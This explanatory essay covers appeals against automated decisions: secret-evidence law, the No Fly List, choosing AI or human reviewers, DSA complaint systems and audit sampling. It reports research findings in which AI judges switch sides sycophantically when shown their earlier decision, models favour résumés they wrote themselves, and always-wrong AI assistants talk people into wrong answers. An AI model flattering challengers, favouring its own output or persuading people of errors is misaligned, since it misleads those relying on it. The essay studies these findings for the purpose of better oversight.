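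The court said it would be enough, for example, to tell a detainee that he was accused of attending a training camp at a particular place between particular dates. He could then offer an alibi or another explanation for being there, even without seeing the evidence. By contrast, the court found that two men accused of raising money for terrorists had not had a fair chance to challenge their detention. They had seen evidence that money moved through bank accounts or came from fraud, but the evidence connecting the money to terrorism was withheld from them.

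The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied the ruling four months later in a case about control orders, which restricted terrorism suspects' movements and contacts. It held that the government must disclose the gist however strong its secret evidence seems. Lord Hoffmann agreed only because he felt bound by the European court's ruling, which he thought was wrong and might destroy the control order system. One reply is that a judge who has heard only one side can't know that the other has no answer.

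The government revoked the orders against two of the men in the case and did not disclose more about them. The gist requirement can therefore force a government to choose between revealing a source and releasing someone it believes is dangerous. In *Tariq* (2011), however, the UK Supreme Court held that the requirement did not apply to an immigration officer's claim that the withdrawal of his security clearance was discriminatory, partly because his liberty was not at stake.

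Some of the strongest criticism of the system has come from special advocates. When the government proposed extending closed hearings to more civil cases, most of them signed a response in 2011 in which they called such hearings inherently unfair. They complained that they could rarely speak to the person after seeing the secret case, and that in practice they could not call their own witnesses. Parliament extended closed hearings anyway in 2013.

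These rules bind governments and courts, not marketplaces, but the distinction between specific and general allegations is useful for any decision. A seller who is told only of "suspicious activity" has nothing to answer. If the notice says "You ship from the same warehouse as two accounts we closed for counterfeiting", the seller can explain about the storage firm, and the marketplace doesn't have to name the accounts or describe the rest of the agent's search.

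### The No Fly List

The US government bars people on its No Fly List from flights to, from, within or over the country. Someone it turned away at an airport could complain to the Department of Homeland Security, which would review the case and send a letter that neither confirmed nor denied that the person was on the list. People could go through this process, and then through a court, without learning whether they were on the list.

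Thirteen US citizens challenged this process. One of them, Ayman Latif, was a Marine Corps veteran who couldn't fly home from Egypt for medical assessments and lost disability benefits of $899 a month. In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon ruled that the process violated their constitutional right to due process. Because the government needed only a reasonable suspicion to list someone, the court thought simple factual errors would probably go uncorrected if the person was never told the reasons.

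The judge pointed to Rahinah Ibrahim, whom officials had put on the list in 2004 through human error. The government soon took her off the list but revoked her student visa. She remained in a wider terrorism database until September 2006, seven months after officials concluded that she had no connection to terrorism.

The court ordered the government to design a new process for telling the plaintiffs whether they were on the list and giving them reasons they could answer. It suggested providing unclassified summaries or letting a lawyer with a security clearance see the secret reasons. The government could still withhold information in a particular case for national security, but a court had to be able to review that decision.

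The government introduced its new process in 2015. *Kashem v. Barr* (Fisher, 2019), the federal appeals court's ruling on that process, describes how it works. Someone who is on the No Fly List now receives a letter confirming it. If they ask for more, a second letter gives the criterion they supposedly meet and sometimes an unclassified summary of the supporting information. They can respond and request a further review, and the head of the Transportation Security Administration makes the final decision. Several of the plaintiffs learned they were not on the list.

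Four of the men who remained on the list argued that this was still not enough. Three of them had received fairly detailed allegations, such as weapons training in Somalia. The fourth had received a single sentence, in which the government expressed concern about the nature and purpose of his 2010 trip to Yemen. He could guess what the case was about but not what he was supposed to have done in Yemen. His allegation seems closer to a general assertion than the training camp allegation in the European case was, although the European ruling concerned detention, not a ban on flying.

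The appeals court upheld the process as applied to these men, finding that it was adequate or that any shortcomings had not affected the result. It noted that none of them had submitted evidence in response to the allegations, and it left open whether the process would be fair in other cases. The ACLU, which represented the men, objects on its page *Kashem et al. v. Barr et al* that the government still keeps its full reasons secret, withholds evidence in the men's favour, and refuses them a live hearing where they could show they were credible and question witnesses. The 2015 process therefore reliably gives people notice and a rule, but it gives them the facts only when the government thinks it safe and does not give them the underlying evidence.

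Removing a person from the list is another way to avoid explaining why they were on it. Yonas Fikre, a US citizen, alleges that FBI agents told him in Sudan that he was on the list and offered to help get him off it if he would inform on members of his mosque in Portland. He refused and later sued. The government removed him from the list in 2016 and asked the courts to dismiss the case, arguing that there was nothing left to decide. It later promised not to relist him on the information it then had.

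In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously let the lawsuit continue. The government had not shown that it wouldn't put Fikre back on the list if he did the same things again, and it did not say in its promise what those things were. The government had warned that such lawsuits could force it to disclose classified information, according to The Hill's *Supreme Court unanimously rules against government in No Fly List case*. Justice Alito wrote separately that the ruling did not require it to disclose any.

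The decision made it harder for the government to end a lawsuit by removing the plaintiff from the list, but it did not change what the government tells people who are on it. Law360's *Federal Bureau of Investigation, et al., Petitioners v. Yonas Fikre* reports that another appeals court relied on the ruling in August 2025 when it revived a former airman's claim about his past listing. Both rulings let the men keep asking a court for the reasons they were listed, though neither ruling gave them those reasons.

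## Who should decide the appeal?

The marketplace in the earlier example could send the suspended seller's appeal back to the same agent, or to a different AI system, an employee or an outside body. Any of them might uphold a wrongful suspension or reinstate a real counterfeiter.

| Reviewer | Accuracy | Independence | Cost | Speed | Power to change the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same agent | May repeat its mistake, or give way to anyone who argues with it | None | Very low | Minutes | Whatever the marketplace allows |
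| Different AI system | Finds some mistakes that the agent missed and repeats others | A different model, but the same operator and policy | Low | Minutes | Whatever the marketplace allows |
| Employee | Can make checks that the AI can't, but often defers to it | Works for the marketplace | Moderate | Hours to weeks | Can usually end a suspension but not change the policy |
| Outside body | Depends heavily on the records it receives | Strong if the marketplace controls neither its members nor its money | High | Weeks to months | Anything from advice to binding orders |

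### Asking the same agent again

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested how AI models respond when someone challenges their decisions. They took 15 cases that had divided appeal judges in the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, and had each model decide them on the facts. They then gave the model an argument for the opposite result. In one version of the test the model also saw its own earlier decision, and in another it did not.

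When shown its earlier decision, Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched sides in 55% or 66% of trials, depending on how much reasoning the researchers allowed it. Without the earlier decision, it switched in 11% or 18%. GPT-5.1 switched in at most 11% of trials when shown its earlier decision. Suttle and Lillis attribute Claude's behaviour to sycophancy, a tendency, learned in training, to agree with the user. The cases had no agreed answer, so switching was not necessarily a mistake, but the argument was the same whether or not the model saw its earlier decision. A seller's chances could therefore depend on which model the marketplace had bought and whether the software showed it the original decision.

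A model may also favour its own writing. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, 2025) found that models screening job applications strongly favoured résumés they had written over ones written by people. In simulated hiring, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own. If appeals work similarly, the agent will tend to favour its own two paragraphs over the seller's letter, unless the seller wrote the letter with the same model.

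### How much a second system adds

A system that wrongly flags 3% of innocent users will flag 30,000 out of a million. If they all appeal to a second system with the same error rate, and its errors are unrelated to the first system's, it will wrongly reject 900 of the appeals. If it instead repeats half of the first system's errors, it will wrongly reject 15,000.

Let e be the error rate of both systems and r the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The second system repeats a share e + r(1 − e) of the first system's errors. Repeating half of them corresponds to a correlation of about 0.48.

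Correlations between real AI reviewers can be that high. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested which planted errors in scientific papers six AI systems could find, and the correlations between pairs of systems ranged from 0.2 to 0.54. At those correlations, the second system in the example would repeat between 22% and 55% of the wrongful flags. Checking papers is a different job from judging sellers, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that the choice of the second system matters a great deal. Two of the best systems had almost unrelated results on errors in citations and numbers (a correlation of about 0.04).

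Buying better models may not help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. On one collection of multiple-choice tests, two models that both got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, according to Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (With three wrong options to choose from, chance alone would produce a match a third of the time.)

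Song also ran an experiment with 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, all written by one AI model. Two reviews by that same model, each in a fresh session, found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of those reviews with one by another company's model raised the share to 56.7%. This was not significantly better than two reviews by the other company's strongest model, so the gain may have come from that model's ability rather than from using a different model. A cheaper model from another company did no better than the original model checking its own work. Song could not fully verify the records of the same-model reviews, which makes the comparison less certain.

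### When AI judges agree with each other

Agreement between two AI systems is weak evidence that a decision was right. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three AI judges and three people scored legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The AI judges agreed with each other more than the people did about how comprehensive the reasoning was (0.41 compared with 0.09, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But each AI judge's scores correlated only weakly with the people's consensus, between 0.16 and 0.33. The AI judges were consistent because they shared a way of scoring that the people did not use.

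Newer models do better on some measures. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 compared research ideas and gave the same verdict 82% of the time. They exactly matched human judges only about 64% of the time, though many of the mismatches involved ties. Models and people gave directly opposite verdicts in at most 10% of comparisons, about as often as two people did.

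Details that should be irrelevant can change an AI judge's verdict. When Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the two sides' arguments, the winner changed in 11% to 18% of trials with the large commercial models, and in 58% with the worst small one. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that AI judges gave the same verdict on repeated trials 86% of the time and agreed with other AI judges 76% of the time. Changing the prompt template could also change their verdicts. An operator can reduce this problem by running every appeal several times in each order and sending it to a person if the results differ.

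Unequal advocates are harder to deal with. Suttle and Lillis had AI models of different abilities argue the cases and assigned them to sides at random, so the merits could not explain why some won more often. The better advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time on average, depending on the judge, and up to 90% when the strongest faced the weakest. A seller typing an appeal on a phone in a second language would be arguing against the agent's fluent reasons. Two law graduates who compared the same 180 pairs of arguments agreed on the stronger one in only 100, so people are not obviously better judges.

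### An AI reviewer for sellers' appeals

In *Reviewing the Reviewer*, Du, Li and Huang (2026), two of whom work at Amazon, describe an AI system that began reviewing sellers' appeals on a large e-commerce platform in January 2026. On this platform, one employee considers the appeal first, and a more senior employee re-examines the rejections. The senior employees often reversed a rejection because they had made an extra check, such as looking up a supplier in a registry, rather than because they had reasoned better from the same file.

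The AI system searches past appeals for similar disputes and identifies which checks settled them. It then looks in the new file for the evidence needed to complete those checks. If essential evidence is missing, the system requests it instead of guessing. In tests on past cases, an ordinary language model agreed with the senior employees 70.8% of the time. Letting it request more information raised this to 87.5%, and the full system reached 95.8%.

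In its first four weeks of live use, the system matched the senior employees' decisions in 132 of 136 cases. It favoured reinstating 47 of the 48 sellers the employees reinstated, and none of those they kept blocked. In some of the mismatches, the employees had used tools the system lacked, such as physical checks of warehouse stock.

This is the strongest evidence that AI can review this kind of appeal, but it measures agreement with the platform's own staff. If those staff treated a shared warehouse as proof of common control, a system that learned from their past decisions would probably do the same. The senior employees reversed more than a third of the 136 rejections that reached them, which shows the value of a second look by a person.

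### People who check machines

Psychologists have studied deference to machines for decades. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 1999 study in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and did fewer of their own checks when the automation was present.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran one of the largest recent experiments, with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system, which was fair for some of them and discriminatory for others. They followed the advice in only about 55% of cases, but they were no more likely to reject it when it was discriminatory. The EU Policy Lab (2025) adds that the fair system reduced gender bias in the final decisions without eliminating it, so the quality of the AI mattered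 more than the human check.

Expertise helps somewhat when the AI is wrong. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), trained tutors and members of the public saw AI suggestions while making decisions about tutoring. When the suggestion was wrong, the tutors answered wrongly 66% of the time and the public 75.5%. People who saw no suggestion made fewer mistakes on the same questions.

*EduPanel* (2026) is closer to an appeal, because it asked experts to check decisions that an AI judge had already made. The judge assessed teaching videos, and the researchers planted errors in its output. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly disputed 10% of the correct results. They also rarely acted on their doubts, revising their own ratings in 21% of instances where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. If reviewers caught 44% of the 30,000 wrongful flags in the earlier example, 16,800 people would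 still lose their appeals.

Practice alone may not stop reviewers from deferring to the AI. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer questions about physics, logic and probability, then discuss some of them with an AI that argued for a particular answer. In the first of four experiments, with 123 students, an AI that was always wrong persuaded participants 21% of the time when they learned the right answer after each conversation, and 48% of the time when they did not. Appeal reviewers usually work without such feedback. If the seller loses and gives up, the reviewer will never find out about the storage firm.

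However, the experiments on deference don't include a person pointing out the mistake, as real appeals do. A reviewer may well overlook a wrong inference about a warehouse in a long file, but is less likely to miss it when the storage firm's letter is on top.

### Getting reviewers to form their own view

One way to reduce deference is to hide the original decision at first. The reviewer reads the complaints, the shipping records and the seller's response, records a provisional decision, and only then reads the agent's reasons. Experiments on advice often use this order. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), participants gave an answer and rated their confidence in it before they saw the AI's advice.

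Having reviewers record a first view before they read the agent's reasons is probably not enough by itself. The participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments had also answered the questions beforehand, and the AI still talked many of them into wrong answers. But the record is useful for audits. If a reviewer often decides to reinstate sellers and then changes their mind after reading the agent's reasons, the operator can check whether those changes were justified. The reviewer also needs to be able to search beyond the file, because the agent chose the evidence in it even if its conclusion is hidden.

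Another design has the AI argue both sides. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked 450 people to report illegal posts and choose the German criminal law that each post broke. Some worked without help, some saw one recommended law with a reason, and some saw arguments for and against several laws. When the AI was wrong, people who saw arguments on both sides chose more accurately than those who saw a single recommendation. The single recommendation made people quicker when the AI was right, but it did not improve the reasons they wrote and could make them worse. A marketplace could require its agent to write the best case for the seller alongside the case for suspension.

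Operators can also slow reviewers down or test their accuracy. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment on predicting diabetes in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance on AI and made decisions more accurate. Jones and colleagues' results suggest giving each reviewer some appeals whose correct outcome is already known, and telling the reviewer afterwards which ones they got wrong.

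None of these designs helps with a case that a reviewer never sees. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out that human oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers. If the marketplace's software passed on only the appeals where its confidence was low, no reviewer would see the mistakes it made with high confidence.

### An AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association, which runs private alternatives to court, offers a service in which AI drafts the decision and a person issues it. The association launched the service in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone, according to its *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The developers trained the AI on the association's past construction awards and refined it with examples labelled by experts, according to *The AI Arbitrator*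 by the law firm Troutman.

The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* describes how the process works. The parties submit their claims and evidence, the AI summarises them, and the parties check the summary for accuracy. The AI then analyses the evidence and drafts an award with references to the record. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if necessary, and issues the final award. The American Arbitration Association (2025) estimates that this process costs at least 35% less than an ordinary case of the same kind and takes 20% to 25% less time.

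The parties' check of the summary is the most useful part of the process for other kinds of appeal. The parties know the dispute best, and they see how the AI has understood their case before that affects the result. In the seller's case, a summary that mentioned a "shared business address" would have let the seller explain about the storage firm. The final human check raises the same doubts as any other review of a finished draft, because the arbitrator may defer to the draft.

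There is little evidence yet of how well the service works, because it had not issued an award by March 2026. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) attributes this partly to the requirement that both parties agree to use it. In enforcement, the suspended person rarely has any say in who hears the appeal. The service also considers only documents, which rules out cases that depend on whether a witness is believable, as Mayer Brown (2025) notes. Many fraud appeals are cases of this kind. Courts may also limit the use of AI in arbitration. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* discusses a Canadian decision that set aside an arbitration award for relying too heavily on AI, and raises the question of how anyone could detect such reliance in an award without obvious blunders.

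### What makes a reviewer independent

A reviewer can be independent of the operator's interests, of the first system's errors, or of both. An outside tribunal might have no reason to favour the marketplace but still make the same mistakes if it used the same AI model. An employee who ignored the agent's reasons and phoned the storage firm would check the facts independently, but would still have a boss who wanted fewer reinstatements.

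*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) observes that a platform's second review is not independent of the first, because both use the same policy, training and tools. A platform that reverses a removal on appeal concedes a mistake under its own rules, but outsiders learn much less when it upholds a removal, because both reviews may rest on the same misunderstanding.

A reviewer's independence from the operator's interests depends first on who appoints the reviewer and who can remove them. Unlike a contract that the operator can decline to renew, a fixed term protects a reviewer who rules against the operator. Independence also depends on funding. The operator may have to pay for the reviews, but it should not be able to cut the budget after losing, or pay per case in a way that rewards quick rejections. The UN Ombudsperson lacks adequate protection in both respects, with a consultant's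 contract and no control over the office's budget.

The reviewer also needs access to the agent's full records. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* adds that the operator should not decide which cases the reviewer may hear. It would accept an internal appeals unit separate from the original decision-makers, provided people can appeal further to an outside body.

A reviewer's ruling should bind the operator, or at least take effect unless someone senior rejects it publicly and gives reasons. The Ombudsperson's recommendations to delist take effect almost automatically, so the office has more practical power than its weak position suggests, and an advisory reviewer with perfect job security could achieve less.

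The operator's targets should not apply to reviewers, who must be able to overrule the agent without harming their careers. If the marketplace expects each employee to handle 100 appeals a day, or questions anyone who reinstates more than 10% of sellers, it has largely decided the appeals in advance. Outside bodies can face this pressure too, as Michigan's administrative law judges found when they criticised the state's automated fraud findings.

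### Is a person owed a human decision?

Many people feel that only another person should be able to take away someone's livelihood. One argument is that dignity requires a fair hearing, in which the decision-maker listens, could be persuaded, and takes responsibility for the answer. Suttle and Lillis describe the legal tradition behind this view, in which a community appoints judges for their good judgment and expects them to make their own decisions. On this view, a system that calculates an answer has not heard the seller, even if the answer is right.

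*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says that humans control a system only if it responds to human reasons and its behaviour can be traced to a person who understood it and could influence it. If one agent suspends the seller and another rejects the appeal, there may be no such person to hold responsible. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* argues more broadly that accuracy does not give anyone the right to decide, since people also ask who made the rules and whether they can challenge them.

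The counterargument is that the seller mostly needs a correct answer soon. Du and colleagues describe a fairly typical complex appeal that went through three stages and took 107 days. An accurate machine that could have settled it in an hour would have spared the seller more than three months without income. Human review may also be worse than its defenders imagine. Neither argument for it holds when an employee approves the agent's draft after 48 seconds, because that employee has not listened to the seller and does not understand the decision well enough to be responsible for it. An operator can also be legally responsible for every decision, including those that no employee has seen.

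The reply is strongest for people who win their appeals. Hardly anyone who got their account back within an hour would ask for a slower decision by a human. Someone who loses has more reason to want a person to consider what they said and explain the result, and they are the one harmed if the machine is wrong. An operator could therefore let AI reinstate people on its own but require a human to reject an appeal. Under that rule, 47 of the sellers in Du and colleagues' 136 cases could have had their accounts back at once, and employees would have had 89 appeals left to decide.

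This arrangement can wrongly reinstate counterfeiters. There were no wrongful reinstatements among 47 cases, which is encouraging, but with so few cases the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. It might also rise once counterfeiters learned which appeals succeeded. Wrongful reinstatements would mostly harm the operator and its customers, whereas mistakes under automatic rejection would harm innocent sellers.

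## How can appeals cope with millions of decisions?

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an operator's software makes 1,000,000 enforcement decisions in a year and gets 30,000 of them (3%) wrong. If people appeal 20% of the wrong decisions and 5% of the 970,000 correct ones, the operator receives 6,000 justified appeals and 48,500 unjustified ones. A perfect reviewer would overturn 11% of these 54,500 decisions. At 30 minutes each, the reviews would take 27,250 hours, or about a year's work for 17 full-time employees. The other 24,000 wrong decisions would stand because nobody appealed them.

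Getting more wrongly penalized people to appeal reduces errors more than improving the reviewers does. Reviewers who caught only half of the mistakes that reached them would leave 27,000 errors, and perfect reviewers would still leave 24,000. If 40% of the wrongly penalized people appealed to a perfect reviewer, 18,000 would remain.

### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

Let e be the share of decisions that are wrong, a the share of wrongly hit people who appeal, and b the share of everyone else who appeals. With a perfect reviewer,

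overturn rate = ea / (ea + (1 − e)b).

The overturn rate equals the error rate only if innocent and guilty people are equally likely to appeal (a = b). Throughout the table, the error rate is 3% and 24,000 errors remain, but the overturn rate ranges from 3% to 38%.

| Wrongly hit people who appeal | Others who appeal | Total appeals | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 15,700 | 38% |
| 20% | 5% | 54,500 | 11% |
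| 20% | 20% | 200,000 | 3% |

A low overturn rate doesn't prove that an operator's decisions are accurate, because it may only reflect a large number of appeals with no merit. If 18% of the people it rightly penalized appealed, an operator could get 10% of its decisions wrong and still overturn only 11% of appeals.

### Appeals under the Digital Services Act

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), an EU law on online services, created what is probably the largest system of appeals against automated enforcement. Article 17 requires a service that removes content or restricts an account to send the user a statement of reasons. The statement must give the facts behind the decision, the rule the user supposedly broke, any use of automation, and the ways to challenge the decision.

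Article 20 requires online platforms to run a free internal complaints system, open for at least six months after each decision. Qualified staff must supervise the handling of complaints, and platforms may not fully automate these decisions. Article 21 lets users take the dispute to an outside body certified by a national regulator. The body normally has 90 days to decide. The platform must cooperate in good faith but does not have to obey the ruling, and the user can still go to court.

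These articles protect companies as well as individuals. A marketplace seller in the EU who traded through a limited company would therefore have rights under them, though not under Article 22 of the GDPR. Small platforms are exempt from Articles 20 and 21.

In the Digital Services Act's first two years, users appealed against 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' internal systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, or about 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The Commission rightly presents the reversals as a success for users, but the platforms had also made the decisions they reversed. The figures cover decisions about single posts as well as whole accounts.

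About 115 million internal appeals failed, and very few went further. In the first half of 2025, outside bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. They overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

Some internal appeals may fail because users have no way to explain themselves. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook's and Instagram's appeal systems did not let users add explanations or evidence. Platforms that breach their appeal duties risk fines of up to 6% of global revenue, according to the law firm RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026).

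### Winning by default

Appeals Centre Europe, based in Dublin, is one of the certified bodies. It handles disputes about six social media platforms, and users pay nothing. It started with a grant from the trust that administers Meta's Oversight Board, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society.

Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It found about 12,400 eligible and issued 10,285 decisions, taking 65 days on average. It examined the disputed material in 2,907 cases, overturning the platform's decision in 1,714 and upholding it in 1,193. In the other 7,378 cases the platform did not send the material within 30 days, so the Centre ruled for the user by default.

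The Centre's results need careful reading. It ruled for users in 88% of its decisions, but it disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases it examined and found an actual mistake in 17% of its decisions. Similarly, it ruled for users in more than three-quarters of its first 1,500 decisions, but RTÉ reports that around two-thirds of those rulings were defaults.

Even the 59% does not measure wrongful enforcement, because many of the disputes came from people who wanted a platform to remove someone else's post. The Centre overturned 63% of decisions to leave content up, 52% of decisions to remove the user's own content, and 35% of account suspensions.

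The last figure comes from fewer than 150 cases, although more than 5,000 eligible users had challenged a suspension. Meta supplied the relevant content in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 cases about Facebook and Instagram accounts. Platforms sometimes said they couldn't find the content, or sent only the text of the user's profile. The Centre asks for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. That request would work even less well for an AI agent's decisions, because an agent may suspend someone over a pattern rather than a single post.

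### Bans on Facebook and Instagram

In September 2026, Meta shut down the accounts of Jasmine Ault, a Toronto woman who had been on Facebook for 20 years. The Canadian Press' *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (2026) reports that she could reach only chatbots, which did not resolve the problem. CBC News found that Meta closed her appeal within minutes and refused her another, according to SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026). Meta has not said publicly which rule she broke, and she suspects someone tried to hack her account.

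Other users describe similar treatment. A reader told AARP that a permanent ban had arrived within minutes of an appeal. LatAm Journalism Review's *Meta's AI support leaves deplatformed journalists talking to a machine* describes a small Brazilian newspaper that lost a page with 45,000 followers after an AI system flagged three job advertisements as fraudulent. The newspaper said it had checked the advertisements with the employers. Slow appeals are also a problem. A Calgary music producer told CTV News that he had waited about 130 days for an answer.

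Camille Hanson and her husband, working from Portugal, taught English to nearly a million followers. Meta rejected her appeal after a week and told her she could not request another review, according to The Next Web's *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (2026), which draws on reporting by the New York Times. That could only have applied to Meta's own process, because Article 21 of the Digital Services Act entitles users in the EU to go to an outside body.

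Human review did not always help either. The BBC heard from more than 500 people in 2025 for *Angry, confused and worried about police*, including a former London teacher it calls Ryan. Meta banned him in May over alleged child sexual exploitation, and the BBC understands that a human moderator confirmed the ban in June. Instagram restored his account in late July with an apology, then banned him again hours after the BBC asked about his case. ABC7 Chicago's *Facebook, Instagram pages disabled after being wrongly accused of 'child endangerment'* reports on another user who won an appeal, lost her page a second time and had to appeal again. If an operator restores an account without correcting whatever triggered the ban, the same system may well ban it again.

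Many people got their accounts back by going around the appeals system. Meta frequently reversed bans after the BBC raised them with its press office. A reproductive health centre at Emory University lost its appeal but regained its account after reaching someone at Meta, according to Fortune (2025). These reversals suggest that ordinary appeals missed mistakes that an attentive person could find quickly. They don't show how often Meta is wrong, because journalists pick sympathetic cases.

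Meta told the New York Times that its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. It also said its older tools had banned the five accounts the newspaper asked about. Even if the comparison is right, 13% fewer mistakes would leave 26,100 people wrongly penalized in the earlier example.

Error rates also depend on the denominator. SmarterArticles quotes a Meta executive's January 2025 estimate that one or two in ten removals may have been mistakes. It also quotes a later statement by Meta that less than 0.1% of all content produced in a quarter was removed incorrectly. Both could be accurate. If a platform removes 0.5% of all posts and 15% of those removals are wrong, it has wrongly removed 0.075% of all posts. Someone whose post was removed needs the 15% figure, because it measures how often removals are wrong.

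### Millions of insurance denials

US health insurers provide some of the best data on how many people appeal. Refusing to pay for treatment is not an enforcement decision, since the insurer is not usually accusing the patient of anything, but the patient faces a similar choice about whether to contest it.

Insurers often require a doctor to get approval, called prior authorisation, before treating a patient. *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), by the US health policy organisation KFF, analyses the largest insurers' figures for 2025. Insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals of non-urgent requests in Medicare Advantage, the private plans mainly for older people. The figure was 47% in Medicaid plans for people on low incomes and 43% in plans sold through the federal insurance marketplace. The government does not require insurers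 to publish the number of appeals behind these percentages.

The data for Medicare Advantage in 2024 are fuller, though they cover a different set of requests. Insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests. Patients or doctors appealed 11.5% of those refusals, and insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of the decisions appealed, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026).

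That is about 380,000 successful appeals, but they provide very little evidence about the 3.6 million refusals that nobody contested. The insurers' error rate would be about 9% if all of those refusals were correct and 98% if all of them were mistakes. Both extremes are implausible, and the published figures don't narrow the range. KFF adds that even a reversal may not indicate a mistake, since the doctor may have left a document out of the original request.

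Patients rarely appeal when an insurer refuses to pay for treatment they have already received. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) counts about 85 million refused claims from in-network providers. Patients appealed against at least 262,982 of them, or about 0.3%, and insurers upheld 66% of the refusals they reconsidered. At insurers that reported at least ten appeals to an independent reviewer, patients took only 4% of the upheld refusals to one. In a 2023 survey, only 40% of consumers thought they had a legal right to an independent review.

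In Medicare Advantage, if an insurer rejects an appeal about prior authorisation, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, so patients don't need to know they can request one. A federal inspector has suggested that this gives insurers a reason to consider the first appeal carefully, which may help explain their higher overturn rate. The comparison can't prove this, because patients and treatments also differ between markets. The automatic review also begins only after someone has made a first appeal, and in 2024 no one appealed nearly nine in ten refusals.

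### When AI writes the appeal

Language models can draft an appeal in seconds, which should help people who write badly, are ill or are unfamiliar with the rules. KFF expects AI tools to help patients and doctors contest refusals, but gives no figures on whether these tools have increased the number of appeals or the share that succeed.

The effect of AI tools on an operator would depend on who used them. Suppose that the tools raised the appeal rate among people wrongly penalised in the original example from 20% to 60%, and did not affect anyone else. The operator would get 66,500 appeals instead of 54,500, and only 12,000 errors would remain. That benefit would easily justify the extra reviews. But if the tools also raised the rate among those correctly penalised from 5% to 30%, there would be 309,000 appeals. The same number of errors would remain, but the reviews would take 154,500 hours,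 and reviewers would reject more than 94% of the appeals. Overworked reviewers who expect nearly every appeal to fail might start to skim.

Appeals can increase for reasons other than AI. Appeals Centre Europe received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025, but it does not attribute the rise to AI. Over that year, it began accepting disputes about Instagram, account suspensions and scams, and campaign groups submitted cases in bulk.

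AI drafting makes good writing a less useful sign of a good case. Reviewers would do better to ask for evidence they can check. A letter from the storage firm would help the suspended seller more than three eloquent pages, and a form with the question "Which fact is wrong, and what shows it?" would take less time to review than an essay. Forged documents would remain a problem, so the reviewer may need to phone the firm.

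Operators can also limit abusive appeals. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to temporarily stop processing complaints, after a warning, from people who frequently submit obviously unfounded ones. This may work against a single persistent complainant, but not when 291,000 people each submit one weak appeal. Refusing to hear them all would shut out many innocent people.

### Dealing with the most harmful cases first

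An operator with too few reviewers can review the appeals with the most at stake first. US insurers already do this with requests for prior authorisation. In 2025 they had 72 hours to answer an urgent request and about two weeks to answer any other. A request generally counts as urgent if the ordinary wait could seriously endanger the patient's life, health or recovery.

Suppose the operator in the example could pay for only 10,000 hours of review, enough for 20,000 of the 54,500 appeals. If it chose appeals at random, it would correct about 2,200 errors. Choosing by severity might correct no more errors, but the corrections would go to people who had lost an income or the means to pay rent.

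Triage fails when the operator misjudges what is at stake. A suspended hobby account and a suspended shop may look identical in its records, and a cancer patient's support group may look like any other Facebook group. The operator can ask people how the decision affects them, but people will learn to claim an emergency. If urgent appeals keep arriving, the operator may also never review the less urgent ones. A maximum waiting time would prevent this, but some urgent cases would then wait longer.

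### Reviewing a random sample

Reviewing a random sample of decisions can find errors affecting people who never appeal. The operator, or preferably an outside auditor, reviews each sampled decision fully, whether or not anyone has complained.

If the true error rate were 3%, a sample of 2,000 cases would contain about 60 errors. The standard error of the estimate would be the square root of 0.03 × 0.97 / 2,000, or about 0.38 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about 0.75 points. The review would take 1,000 hours, compared with 27,250 for all the appeals. The auditor could estimate that the software had made between 22,500 and 37,500 mistakes. Since appeals corrected 6,000, between 16,500 and 31,500 would remain, an estimate that could not be made from appeals alone, however many were filed.

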